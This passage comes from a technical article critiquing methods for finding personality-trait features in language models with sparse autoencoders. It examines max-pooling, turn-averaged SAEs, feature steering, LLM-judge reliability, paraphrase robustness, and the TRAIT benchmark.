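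Max-pooling also makes the search sensitive to the length of the reactions. A feature that is active on a random 5 per cent of tokens will be active at least once in 40 per cent of 10-token reactions and 46 per cent of 12-token reactions. If the low reactions had 10 tokens and the high reactions had 12, the expected difference over 500 pairs would be 29. If the high reactions had 16 tokens, it would be 79, almost enough to make the feature a candidate even if it had nothing to do with personality. The five printed pairs have reactions of nearly equal length, so this is probably a minor problem here, but it could be serious in data where reactions vary more in length.

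### Averaging over a whole answer

A trait ought to colour a whole answer, which is a reason to average over tokens instead of looking for a peak. Other searches for personality features rank features by differences in mean activation. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, went further and trained the SAE itself on averages. For each turn, meaning one message in a conversation, they took the mean of the residual-stream vectors over all its tokens:

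x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) / T

They then trained an otherwise standard SAE to reconstruct x̄. Details that change from token to token, such as grammar or which word comes next, largely cancel in the mean, while tone and topic remain because they affect many tokens. An SAE trained on single tokens reconstructs the mean poorly. In their experiments on the model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, its relative reconstruction error was 0.162 on tokens but 0.355 on means, compared with 0.097 for the SAE trained on means.

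Der and colleagues also compared ways of summarising ordinary token-level features. In one test, a language model read descriptions of a turn's features and had to pick that turn out of ten. It succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time with max-pooled features, 87.0 per cent with features summed over the tokens, and 73.9 per cent with the turn-averaged SAE. In another test, the model chose which of two feature lists described a turn more completely, and it preferred turn-averaged features to max-pooled ones 79.7 per cent of the time. Max-pooling favours the details that make a text distinctive, while averaging favours its general character.

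This doesn't necessarily count against max-pooling in a search for traits. Zhang and colleagues look for features that recur across many sentences, so a detail peculiar to one sentence adds only one to a count. Their sentences are also short, whereas the turns in Der and colleagues' held-out data average about 170 tokens. Averaging should help most with long answers, where nearly every common feature is active somewhere, so recording only whether a feature was active gives little information.

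Averaging doesn't remove confounds either. To find features for particular personas and traits, Der and colleagues compared answers that Qwen wrote under opposite instructions, such as to be concise or to be thorough, and ranked features by the ratio of their mean activations. Many of the top features matched the intended persona or trait, and for "poetic" all ten turn-averaged features concerned verse or ornate writing. But the top turn-averaged feature for "concise" had the description "Mixed safety refusals and borderline harmful content responses". The same feature ranked fifth for "quantitative" and eighth for "theatrical".

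Der and colleagues say that some highly ranked features have an "unclear or tangential" connection to the persona, and suggest that the instructions may have changed the style unintentionally. The ranking method may also contribute, because a ratio can become huge when a feature is almost never active on one side, even if it is weak on the other. Zhang and colleagues partly protect against this by requiring a minimum activation rate. Der and colleagues also found loosely related features when they used an ordinary SAE with summed activations, but did not measure which type of SAE gave the more relevant list.

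## How is a candidate shown to change what the model writes?

A candidate feature is active more often at one pole of a trait, but it may have no influence on what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues check this by steering the model with each candidate at several strengths and judging whether the answers show more or less of the trait, which they call intervention probing. Earlier checks were looser. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the company's first steering experiments, including the one with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, as qualitative. The researchers turned features up and down to see whether the output changed in intuitive ways.

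### The steering formula

To steer with feature i, Zhang and colleagues add a vector v to the residual stream h at the feature's layer:

v = α · φ_i · W_dec^(i)

h′ = h + v

W_dec^(i) is the feature's direction, φ_i is the highest activation the feature reached during the SAE's training, and α is the steering coefficient. Features differ in how strongly they activate, so the same push could be extreme for one feature and ordinary for another. Multiplying by φ_i puts them on a common scale, where α = 1 is a push as large as the feature's highest recorded activation. Neuronpedia publishes these maxima, so other researchers can compute the same vectors. The vector doesn't depend on the text, so researchers can compute it once and then steer without running the SAE.

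In the toy SAE from the first section, feature C had the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a value of 2.0 on the activation vector (1.2, 1.8). If its highest activation in training was 5, the formula with a coefficient of 0.5 gives v = 0.5 × 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.5, 2.0).

| α | Steered vector | C before ReLU | A before ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.2, 1.8) | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| +0.5 | (2.7, 3.8) | 4.5 | 1.4 |
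| −0.5 | (−0.3, −0.2) | −0.5 | −1.6 |

The positive push raises C by 2.5, as intended, but it also turns on feature A because their directions overlap. Feature directions in a real SAE overlap too, so steering with one feature can change others.

The negative push makes the input to ReLU negative, so ReLU sets C to zero. A stronger negative push would leave C at zero but move the residual stream further in the opposite direction, so steering with −1 is not the same as removing the feature. Researchers also have to test whether the opposite of an extraversion direction produces reserved text, because the SAE doesn't guarantee it.

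In January, Zhang and colleagues described their formula as a simplified version of Anthropic's method, which fixes the feature at a chosen multiple of its maximum and leaves the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. Anthropic's method gives the feature the same strength on every token, whereas Zhang's formula adds a vector, which increases whatever strength the feature already has. The formula has no term for a token's position, so the researchers presumably add the vector at every token. The conscientiousness feature is normally active on the full stop that ends a sentence, but steering would add the same amount in the middle of a sentence, putting the model in a state that ordinary text rarely or never produces.

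### Open questions and a judge

Six open questions test each candidate, one for each facet of its trait. Each asks the model to imagine a situation and say how it would behave. The situation for the order facet is one "where minor details are important", and the one for anxiety is "potentially anxiety-inducing". The model answers each question at seven coefficients (0, ±0.25, ±0.5 and ±1), which gives 42 answers per candidate.

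The judge is Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the model that also wrote the matched pairs. For each question, Zhang and colleagues give it the trait's definition, short descriptions of high and low behaviour, and the seven answers in order, labelled with their coefficients. Qwen must return 1 if the answers are grammatical and coherent and show a clear change of polarity that fits the trait, and 0 otherwise. They instruct it to be conservative and return 0 if unsure.

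Open questions suit this test because a model that can only pick option A or B might shift its choice for reasons unrelated to the trait. But the test has several weaknesses. The questions come from the same situation categories as the matched pairs, so they don't show whether a feature works in unfamiliar situations. The judge can see the coefficients, which makes it easier to read a trend into seven slightly different answers. Shuffling the answers and asking the judge to sort them from low to high would be a stricter test. Because Qwen wrote the pairs, a feature for Qwen's stereotype of an extravert could also pass both the search and the test.

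The judge also accepts a trend in either direction, which Zhang and colleagues justify by saying that a feature's orientation is arbitrary. This is true of many directions extracted from a network, but an SAE feature can only be zero or positive, and the search has already recorded the pole at which it is more active. A feature that is active mostly in high-extraversion sentences should make the model more outgoing at positive coefficients. Requiring this match would have ruled out about half of any trends that arise by chance.

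*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that feature steering methods substantially degrade a model's performance even when they control the target behaviour. A judge who checks only grammar, coherence and personality could miss this loss.

### Strong activation, weak effect

Zhang and colleagues print steered answers for three features, all of which separate the poles very well.

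| Trait | Layer, feature | Active in high / low sentences | Frequency difference | Answer at the lowest coefficient | Answer at the highest coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 23, 7508 | 88.4% / 9.6% | 394 | Stays calm and analyses the challenges | Stays calm and analyses the situation |
| Extraversion | 14, 29594 | 93.4% / 25.8% | 338 | Is kind and respectful, and enjoys the situation | Is full of energy and lifts the mood |
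| Openness | 9, 17799 | 97.6% / 18.2% | 397 | Takes part in art and music, for example at exhibitions | Becomes immersed in their beauty |

One candidate feature for conscientiousness has a larger frequency difference than the feature the researchers eventually chose (394 versus 316), and its mean activation is almost 14 times as high in high-conscientiousness sentences as in low-conscientiousness ones. Yet it has almost no effect on the model's answers, which describe someone "calm and focused" at all five strengths shown in the paper. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the feature is largely irrelevant to the output.

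The extraversion feature has the smallest difference of the three but the clearest effect. The change isn't perfectly steady, since the answer at half the negative strength proposes a joke or a riddle, which is hardly less outgoing than the unsteered answer. But the answers at the two ends of the steering range clearly differ in energy. The openness feature has the largest difference but only a subtle effect, mainly because the unsteered answer already describes being immersed in art.

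These examples cover only one question per feature, so they don't show that feature 7508 is inert on every question. The unsteered model already sounds conscientious, so positive coefficients could raise the trait only a little, but negative ones could still lower it a lot. The examples still show that researchers can't choose steering features by frequency difference alone.

### Input features and output features

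A feature can detect something in the text well but have little effect on the text that follows. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, 2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in what the model reads, from output features, which mainly influence the tokens it produces. They measure both roles using the logit lens. A language model's last step turns the residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step directly to a feature's direction, and the 20 highest-scoring tokens show which words the direction favours.

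The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without strongly amplifying the feature. They take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest in the model's predictions for the next word, and calculate

P = (1 − r / |V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, |V| is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Suppose that in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the best of the 20 starts at rank 2,000 with a probability of 0.00002, and that steering lifts it to rank 1 with a probability of 0.8. P then rises from almost zero to about 0.8, and the output score is 0.8.

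In one of their examples, a feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2 is active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically zero. Moderate steering with it has no clear effect, and strong steering makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". In another example, a feature at layer 22 for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produces a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but steering too strongly makes the model repeat "hair".

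Few of the 100 features sampled at random from each layer of two Gemma-2 models scored high on both measures. Arad and colleagues then removed features with low output scores and tested the rest on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. They report a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares their results with another group's published scores. The gains were smaller in their own rerun, where filtering at the strictest threshold raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (86 per cent) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (21 per cent).

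Feature 7508 looks like an input feature, because it responds strongly to conscientious reactions but amplifying it has little effect on what the model writes. However, the layers where these features are found don't fit the pattern that Arad and colleagues reported. In their models, features in the first half of the network had high input scores and output scores near zero, while output features were mostly in the last third. Feature 7508 is at layer 23 of 32, where we would expect output features. All five features that Zhang and colleagues chose are at layers 6 to 13, where we would expect input features.

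The output score may be unsuited to traits, because it measures whether a feature immediately promotes particular words after one short prompt. An extraversion feature at layer 13 can work less directly, because 18 more layers process the changed residual stream before the model produces a token, and the effect can build up over a whole answer. Steering may make the answer livelier even if it doesn't make "energy" the next word after "In my experience,". The models and SAEs also differ, and Zhang and colleagues did not calculate either score. The distinction plausibly describes feature 7508, but the scores would probably have been a poor substitute for reading the steered answers.

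Steering tests only the features that pass the search's thresholds, so it can't recover useful ones that fell below them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) gives a reason to expect such misses. SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, which can have very different activation statistics even though their directions are close. Liu and colleagues examined four ways of ranking features, one of which uses the difference in activation frequency, as Zhang and colleagues do. They compared the top 100 features with sets of the top 50 plus 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Over 32 draws, some of the partly random sets steered better than the top 100.

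This result alone is weak evidence against ranking, because a few of 32 random sets could do better by luck even if the ranking were quite informative. The paper's other experiment, which is more useful, replaced some of the ranked features with features whose directions were similar to those of the top ones. This improved steering, usually by one to three percentage points. With frequency ranking on Llama-2-7B, for example, the success rate for making text less toxic rose from 73.1 to 74.6 per cent. Such small gains suggest that the ranking misses some useful features but is still a reasonable starting point.

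### How reliable is the judge?

To check Qwen's judgements, Zhang and colleagues had three psychologists assess the same 723 candidates. The psychologists first worked independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Before the discussion, their Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.63 for conscientiousness to 0.87 for agreeableness. The full comparison between Qwen's judgements and the psychologists' can be calculated from the published totals.

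| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen accepted | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Qwen rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Qwen found 103 of the 138 features that the psychologists judged valid, or 75 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report this percentage and describe Qwen as an effective auxiliary tool. But Qwen accepted 286 features in total, despite the instruction to be conservative, so only 36 per cent of its picks were valid.

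Qwen did better than picking 286 candidates at random, which would have yielded about 55 valid ones. It agreed with the psychologists on 70 per cent of candidates, but rejecting every candidate would have given 81 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for chance, is about 0.31. That is good enough for a first filter, which is mainly meant to shorten the list without losing too many valid features, but not for a final decision.

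In response, Zhang and colleagues added an expert audit. One psychologist reviews Qwen's labels, and a panel of three settles uncertain cases by discussion and majority vote. According to the July paper, the audit covers the candidates that Qwen accepted, so it can remove false finds but can't recover valid features that Qwen rejected. Even with perfect auditors, the process would have kept 103 valid features from the 723 candidates and lost 35.

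The audit is a substantial improvement because it uses human judgement where Qwen is weakest. But its quality depends largely on one reader, since the panel sees only the cases this reader flags. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the auditor overruled Qwen or how many features remained. They also don't say whether they hid the coefficients from the psychologists, who may have been as prone as Qwen to seeing a trend they expected. Neither paper includes answers steered with random directions, which would have shown how often this happens.

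### One positive label is enough

A candidate passes if it gets a positive label on at least one of its six questions. The July paper writes this as

Σ c_q > 0

where c_q is 1 if the answers to question q show a clear, coherent shift and 0 if they don't. This rule is very lenient. Suppose that a feature has no real effect and that the judge wrongly sees one on 5 per cent of questions. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one positive label is

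1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

so about a quarter of inert features would pass. The next table compares this with stricter rules. It also shows how often each rule would accept a feature with a real effect that the judge recognises on 60 per cent of questions. Both rates are assumptions for illustration.

| Positive labels required | Inert features that pass | Effective features that pass |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 26.5% | 99.6% |
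| At least 2 of 6 | 3.3% | 95.9% |
| At least 3 of 6 | 0.2% | 82.1% |

Requiring two positive labels would remove most of the false finds and lose very few effective features. The judge test suggests that 5 per cent is a realistic error rate. Qwen accepted 183 of the 585 candidates that the psychologists rejected, or 31 per cent. If Qwen applied the one-label rule in that test, an error rate of just over 6 per cent per question would produce this result, though neither paper states whether it did. In that case, much of Qwen's poor precision could come from the rule rather than from errors in reading individual answers.

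The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a feature that makes all answers longer or more cheerful could mislead the judge on several questions at once. The stricter rules would then be less effective than they appear in the table. The audit also reduces the error rate for each label, so the final list is probably much better than Qwen's first selection.

Zhang and colleagues are looking for traits, which should appear in many kinds of situation. A rule that requires a shift on at least three of the six questions, all in the same direction, would test for this much better than a more lenient one. The argument for leniency is that the stricter rule would discard some features, such as one for orderliness that might change only the answer about minor details, but such a feature represents a facet of a trait rather than the whole trait.

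The description of the test also changed between the two papers. In January, Zhang and colleagues said they kept only features with "significant behavioral monotonicity", meaning that behaviour moves steadily along the trait as the coefficient increases. In the July paper, a feature must show a clear polarity change on one question. In their small January study on individualism and collectivism, Zhang and colleagues validated features with a single question. This gave each feature only one chance to pass by mistake, but they learned nothing about other situations.

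### From many valid features to one per trait

The test leaves many features for each of the five traits, about 28 if the 138 that the psychologists accepted were spread evenly. Zhang and colleagues study only one per trait, and neither paper gives a rule for choosing it. The January paper calls each one "a representative feature" and presents it as a case study, while the July paper refers only to the selected features.

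Zhang and colleagues didn't choose the feature by frequency difference alone, since openness feature 17799 has a much larger difference than the one they chose. They may reasonably have preferred features with especially clear answers in the probing test, or ones whose activations were easy to interpret.

The reason for choosing these five features matters because the later results depend heavily on them. If the researchers had tried many features on a benchmark and kept the best, its score would partly reflect luck. Among 28 features that differed only by random noise, the best would typically score about two standard deviations above the average. There is no sign that they did this, and the chosen openness feature barely changes the model's answers on the TRAIT personality benchmark, which would be odd if it had been chosen for its score. But without a stated selection rule, readers can't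 tell whether the five are typical of the valid features or the best of them. Reporting benchmark results for all the valid features, or for a few chosen at random, would show which is true.

### A coefficient of 5 or of 1?

The two papers give different figures for how strongly the researchers steered the model. In January, Zhang and colleagues used coefficients of ±5. They said they were following Anthropic's practice and that ablation experiments had confirmed the choice, but they did not report the results. In July, they reported ±1. Both papers use the same formula and define φ_i as the feature's maximum activation, so the January vectors should be five times as long as the July ones.

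| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths in the printed example answers | ±2.5, ±5 | ±0.5, ±1 |
| Strength in the benchmark tests | ±5 | ±1 |
| Wording of the example answers | Same | Same |
| TRAIT scores and valid rates | Same | Same |

The TRAIT scores match to four decimal places, and the results both papers print for individual social abilities are identical too. A fivefold change in strength could not plausibly leave every answer and score unchanged, so the numbers almost certainly come from the same runs under different labels. The July paper doesn't mention the change in its main text or appendices.

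Zhang and colleagues may have rescaled the coefficients so that the largest became 1, in which case the July formula should contain an additional factor of 5. They may instead have corrected an error in the January figure. The units may also differ. Templeton and colleagues, for example, rescaled their model's activations before training their SAEs, and anyone who builds a steering vector from rescaled values has to convert it back. The January study on individualism and collectivism used coefficients of ±20, and the model still wrote fluent sentences. A push of 20 times a feature's maximum would be very large, so the actual push may have been smaller than the January formula implies.

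The mismatch affects how to interpret the steering, though not the comparison between steered and unsteered answers. At a coefficient of 1, the push equals the feature's strongest natural activation, which supports the July paper's claim that the intervention stays in proportion to activations seen in training. At 5, the push is far outside that range, so an effect on the output would be weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary text.

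It also leaves anyone repeating the experiments unsure which vector to add. The model, the SAEs and the maximum activations are public, so researchers could steer with feature 29594 at both strengths and see which one reproduces the printed answers about jokes, riddles and lively company.

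## What do the selected features respond to?

Steering shows that a feature can change what the model writes, but not what the feature represents. To find out, Zhang and colleagues listed the tokens in the matched pairs on which each of the five chosen features is most active. They then reworded all the pairs and counted the activations again.

### The most active tokens

For each high-pole sentence that activates a feature, Zhang and colleagues tallied the tokens with the highest activation values, up to three per sentence. The percentages below are shares of those sentences. The last column gives the average number of tokens each sentence contributed, calculated from the published percentages.

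| Trait | Most common words | "and" | Tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | gently 18%, offer 13%, empathy 8%, compassion 5% | 24% | 1.9 |
| Conscientiousness | almost none (full stop 99.7%) | 7% | 1.2 |
| Extraversion | energy 16%, enthusiasm 11%, enthusiastically 11%, lively 9%, joy 9% | 16% | 2.6 |
| Neuroticism | feel 30%, unable 5%, consumed 5%, overwhelmed 5% | 45% | 2.3 |
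| Openness | unconventional 21%, norms 12%, conventional 10%, approaches 9%, traditional 9% | 29% | 2.4 |

Most of these words suit their traits, which is some evidence that the search found something relevant. But they also suggest a simpler explanation, that a feature responds to a family of words rather than to the trait. The extraversion words mostly concern liveliness and good cheer, and none of the 20 most common tokens refers to taking charge. Yet the feature is active in 429 high sentences, more than any five facets could supply, so it must also be active in some of the sentences about assertiveness. It may represent something that all extraverted behaviour shares, or Qwen, which wrote the sentences, may have made its assertive characters energetic and enthusiastic too.

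The neuroticism feature has a similar problem with "feel". In the printed pair about the traffic jam, the anxious driver feels hopeless, while the calm one describes what they do. A feature that responds to people reporting their feelings, or only their bad feelings, would separate many such pairs.

For openness, two of the most common words, "conventional" and "traditional", describe the opposite of the trait, probably because open people in these sentences challenge conventional norms and push past traditional boundaries ("challenge" and "boundaries" are also on the list). But the feature may respond to the topic of convention, in which case it would be active on the same words whether the speaker rejects convention or follows it. This would explain why it is active in 102 low sentences, or 44 for every 100 high ones, compared with 9 for every 100 for conscientiousness. It would also fit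 the feature's small effect on the model's choices.

Zhang and colleagues tallied words only in the high sentences, so they could easily check this by tallying the 102 low sentences too. If "traditional" and "conventional" also topped that list, the feature would probably concern convention in general. The tally also omits how often each word occurs without activating the feature, so it doesn't show whether "energy" activates the extraversion feature every time it appears or only when it describes a person.

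### Why a full stop?

The conscientiousness feature is active on the full stop in 346 of the 347 high sentences that activate it. It is active on about 404 tokens across these sentences, so at least 290 of the sentences have only one active token.

This feature activates on full stops, but something earlier in the sentence must determine which ones. Both sentences in each printed pair end with a full stop, so a feature that responded to every full stop would have a frequency difference of about zero, not 316, and would not pass the search.

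Zhang and colleagues conclude that the feature is sensitive to the trait-related meaning of the whole preceding clause. This is plausible because the full stop is the first point at which the model has processed the entire sentence, and it carries little meaning of its own, so its vector has room for information from earlier tokens. Only the complete clause shows whether "meticulously" describes a careful worker or a careful burglar.

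Where a feature activates doesn't show which property of the clause it responds to, though. The high reaction in the printed pair is "I meticulously organize my tasks to fulfill the deadline as agreed", and the low one begins "I procrastinate and dismiss the urgency". The first is more conscientious, but it is also more favourable to the speaker, more formal and more purposeful. A feature for any of these properties could be active on its full stop.

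In January, Zhang and colleagues applied the same interpretation to conjunctions and commas. The case for "and" is weaker because it often joins two trait words, as in "kindness and hope", so an activation on "and" may carry over from the word before it. "And" is also one of the most common words in English, so we can't tell whether 45 per cent is a lot without knowing how often it occurs in these sentences.

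### The paraphrase test

If a feature depends on particular words, its frequency difference should collapse when those words change. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen reword all 500 pairs for each trait, including the situation, while keeping the contrast between high and low. They then counted activations as before. (The January paper names the Instruct version of Qwen3-235B as the paraphraser and the July paper names the Thinking version, but the counts are identical, so one label is probably wrong.)

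| Trait | Original: high / low | Difference | Paraphrased: high / low | Difference | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 157 | 224 / 64 | 160 | 102% |
| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 316 | 349 / 20 | 329 | 104% |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 319 | 446 / 148 | 298 | 93% |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 274 | 252 / 101 | 151 | 55% |
| Openness | 234 / 102 | 132 | 208 / 113 | 95 | 72% |

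All five features still pass the search's threshold of 80, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the features capture trait-related meaning across substantially different wordings. For conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion, the results do show that the features don't depend on the exact original sentences.

Passing the threshold is a poor measure of robustness, however, because it depends on how large a feature's difference was on the original sentences. The neuroticism feature could have lost 70 per cent of its difference and still passed. It lost 45 per cent on the paraphrases, where it activated less often at the high pole and twice as often at the low one. Guessing a sentence's pole from this feature alone would be right for 77 per cent of the original sentences but only 65 per cent of the paraphrases. Much of the feature's apparent sensitivity to neuroticism therefore came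 from the original wording.

The openness feature's difference fell from 132 to 95, which is 15 above the threshold. If we treat the two sets of sentences as independent samples, the change in a feature's difference has a standard deviation of about 20. Chance could therefore explain much of this drop, but not the neuroticism feature's drop of 123. This calculation probably overstates the noise, because the paraphrases describe the same situations and reactions as the originals.

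How much the test proves also depends on how far the paraphrases moved from the original vocabulary. In the one example that Zhang and colleagues print, the kind reaction to the break-up changes as follows:

| Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|
| warm, empathetic support | gentle, understanding encouragement |
| comforting them with kindness and hope | uplifting them with compassion and optimism |

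"Compassion" and "encouragement" are among the 20 most common tokens for the agreeableness feature, and "gentle" is close to "gently", its most common content word. The paraphrase replaced some trait words with others, so a feature for kind vocabulary would be active on both versions. We would therefore expect the agreeableness feature's steady result from either a feature for kindness or a feature for words about kindness.

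The instructions made this outcome likely. Qwen was told to preserve the high or low polarity and was given a description of the trait and facet for reference, but was not told to avoid trait words. The test counts against features that respond to one word or a fixed phrase, but it is poor at detecting those that respond to a broad family of trait words, the topic of convention, a favourable tone or the contrast between "so" and "but", because a faithful paraphrase tends to keep all of these.

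### What happened to "reasoning features"

Researchers have used similar contrasts to look for features that represent reasoning, and surface cues were a serious problem. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that separate worked reasoning from ordinary web text and tried to show that each one responds to something simpler. They used six open models, including the DeepSeek model that Zhang and colleagues studied.

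For each model and layer, they compared 1,000 passages of reasoning with 1,000 of other text, using each feature's highest value in a passage, as in the trait search. They kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d, which is the difference in mean activation divided by the pooled standard deviation. They then found the tokens that most activated each feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary 64-token passages. In the simplest version they added three tokens, less than 5 per cent of the text. If a feature represents reasoning, scattering words like "wait" through a web page shouldn't activate it.

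In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45 and 90 of the 100 features responded to the inserted tokens with at least a small effect (a Cohen's d of 0.2 or more). For the DeepSeek model at layer 19, 77 features responded on one reasoning dataset and 59 on the other. Effects were weaker in the two Gemma-2 models, where 43 to 56 per cent of features responded. In one Gemma-3 model, Ma and colleagues also ranked features by how much more often they were active on reasoning, which is the method closest to the trait search. Of the top 100, 96 responded to inserted tokens.

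The remaining features might have represented reasoning, so Ma and colleagues tested 248 of them in another way. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro guess what activated each feature and write two kinds of counterexample:

- Text without reasoning that should activate the feature. It counted if the activation exceeded half the feature's maximum on the reasoning passages.
- A paraphrase of a highly activating reasoning passage that should not activate it. It counted if the activation stayed below 5 per cent of that maximum.

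One feature was active on passages in which someone solves a problem step by step, such as working out how many stickers Jane has left. Gemini suggested that it responded to "I" together with words like "first", "effectively" and "thoroughly". A passage about someone who "comprehensively stocked the break room with fresh coffee beans" activated it strongly, while an impersonal version of the sticker problem did not. Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, and it rejected 236 with high confidence.

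Ma and colleagues offer a reason why SAEs might favour such cues. In their simplified model, the activation on a reasoning passage is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that always accompanies reasoning, and g is a random vector, spread over many other directions, that stands for all the ways in which reasoning can vary. With an ideal dictionary, the sparsity penalty λ reduces the size of every coordinate by λ/2 and sets the smaller ones to zero. Suppose that a and b are both 1, λ is 0.4 and g is spread over 100 directions. The cue's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The coordinates of g are typically about 0.1, so most of them disappear. The SAE keeps 64 per cent of the cue's squared length but, on average, only about 1 per cent of g's.

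Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K strongest features, which is how He and colleagues trained the Llama Scope SAEs. A trait such as kindness fits the description well, since it can take countless forms while the word "gently" keeps recurring. But in the theoretical model, the varied part has no structure of its own. If the language model's representations of kind acts have something in common, an SAE could give that shared part its own direction.

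The percentages don't apply directly to personality features. Ma and colleagues compared reasoning with web pages, which differ in topic, format and style, so their search was bound to find many surface cues. Matched pairs remove most of these cues, but they don't remove trait words, because those appear in the reactions. Another concern is that the five trait features come from layers 6 to 13 of 32, whereas Ma and colleagues chose middle and late layers because early ones mostly process individual words.

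Their standard is also demanding. They classified each feature by the strongest effect among eight ways of inserting tokens, which makes a large effect easier to find. Some of the paraphrases seem to remove the reasoning along with the cue. In one, a passage in which someone decides how to answer a question about AI research became a plain statement about current trends, on which a reasoning feature should be inactive. Because every feature failed, it is hard to know whether the procedure could detect a genuine reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features, since a model could spread information about reasoning over many of them.

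Steering also can't show whether a feature represents a trait or only words associated with it. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and then reconsider its answer, even though the feature represents only the word. A direction for lively vocabulary could make a model sound extraverted in the same way. In the printed steering example for another extraversion feature, the answer at the highest coefficient uses the words "energy", "enthusiasm" and "lively", which are all common tokens for the chosen extraversion feature.

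### Separating a trait from its vocabulary

Inserting "gently" and "empathy" into neutral sentences would be a good first test of the agreeableness feature. Inserting full stops would reveal little about the conscientiousness feature, because the sentences already contain them. A more general test would use sentences that express the trait without its usual words, or contain those words without expressing the trait. The table gives invented examples for agreeableness, with the results we would expect from a feature that responds to kind words and from one that responds to the speaker's kindness.

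| Test | Example | Kind words | Speaker's kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | She was in tears, and I offered her no comfort, warmth or compassion. | Active | Inactive |
| Reported speech | My sister told me to treat her gently and show some empathy, and I went back to my book. | Active | Inactive |
| Trait without trait words | I put the kettle on, cancelled my evening and stayed until she fell asleep. | Inactive | Active |
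| Trait words without the trait | Heat the milk gently and pour it over the warm bread. | Active | Inactive |

The negation has to come before the trait words. In "Comfort and compassion are things I never offer", the feature could be active on "compassion" before the model reaches "never". Max-pooling would then count the sentence as active, even if the model correctly represented the negation by the end.

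In the reported-speech example, the sister is being kind but the speaker isn't, so a feature for kindness in general might be active on her advice. That would be evidence against the feature representing the speaker's own disposition, but not against it representing agreeable behaviour.

Researchers could combine these tests in new matched pairs, with a kind reaction that has no kind words and a cold reaction that has several. After a friend's break-up, for example, one speaker brings the friend soup, while the other says that empathy and compassion are someone else's job. On such pairs, the frequency difference would be positive for a feature that responds to kindness and negative for one that responds to kind words. On the original pairs and the paraphrases, it would be positive under either explanation.

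The other features need different sentences:

- **Conscientiousness:** "I systematically postponed every task that I had undertaken to complete" is careless behaviour in formal prose, and "Got it all done by five, no bother" is the reverse. Removing the final full stop would show whether the feature needs that token or moves to the last word.
- **Extraversion:** "The energy company wrote an enthusiastic letter about its new tariff" has the vocabulary without an outgoing speaker. "I knew everyone in the queue by name before we reached the door" has the outgoing speaker without the vocabulary.
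- **Neuroticism:** "I feel rested and ready for the meeting" has "feel" without distress. "I checked the lock four times and lay awake until three" has distress without a word for it.
- **Openness:** "I followed the traditional recipe and kept to every convention" has the topic without the trait. "I ordered the one dish that nobody at the table could identify" has the trait without the topic.

A few hundred such sentences per trait would be enough for a useful test. People should write them, because Qwen might use the trait vocabulary that the test needs to avoid.

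## Do the features shift choices in new situations?

The steering tests used the same kinds of situation as the matched pairs, so a feature could pass by making a few familiar answers sound livelier or more anxious. Zhang and colleagues used TRAIT to test whether steering also changes decisions in situations from another source. TRAIT is a personality benchmark in which each item contains a request for advice and four possible courses of action.

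### What TRAIT measures

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024; published at NAACL 2025) introduced TRAIT, a personality test for language models, because questionnaires written for people work badly on them. The eight models tested refused about half the Big Five Inventory questions when they could write their own answers, and reversing the answer scale changed 62 per cent of their responses.

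The researchers started from 71 statements, 44 from the Big Five Inventory and 27 from a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 descriptions of personality. For each description, the researchers drew 20 random situations from ATOMIC10×, a database of commonsense knowledge. GPT-4 then picked the five most relevant and turned them into detailed scenarios. This gave 8,000 items, each with two options that fit a high scorer and two that fit a low scorer.

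One extraversion item is based on the statement "I'm outgoing and sociable". The user walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful. The high-extraversion options are to keep walking with friends or to invite a new friend to a mindfulness class. The low-extraversion options are to walk alone or to take up a quiet, solitary hobby.

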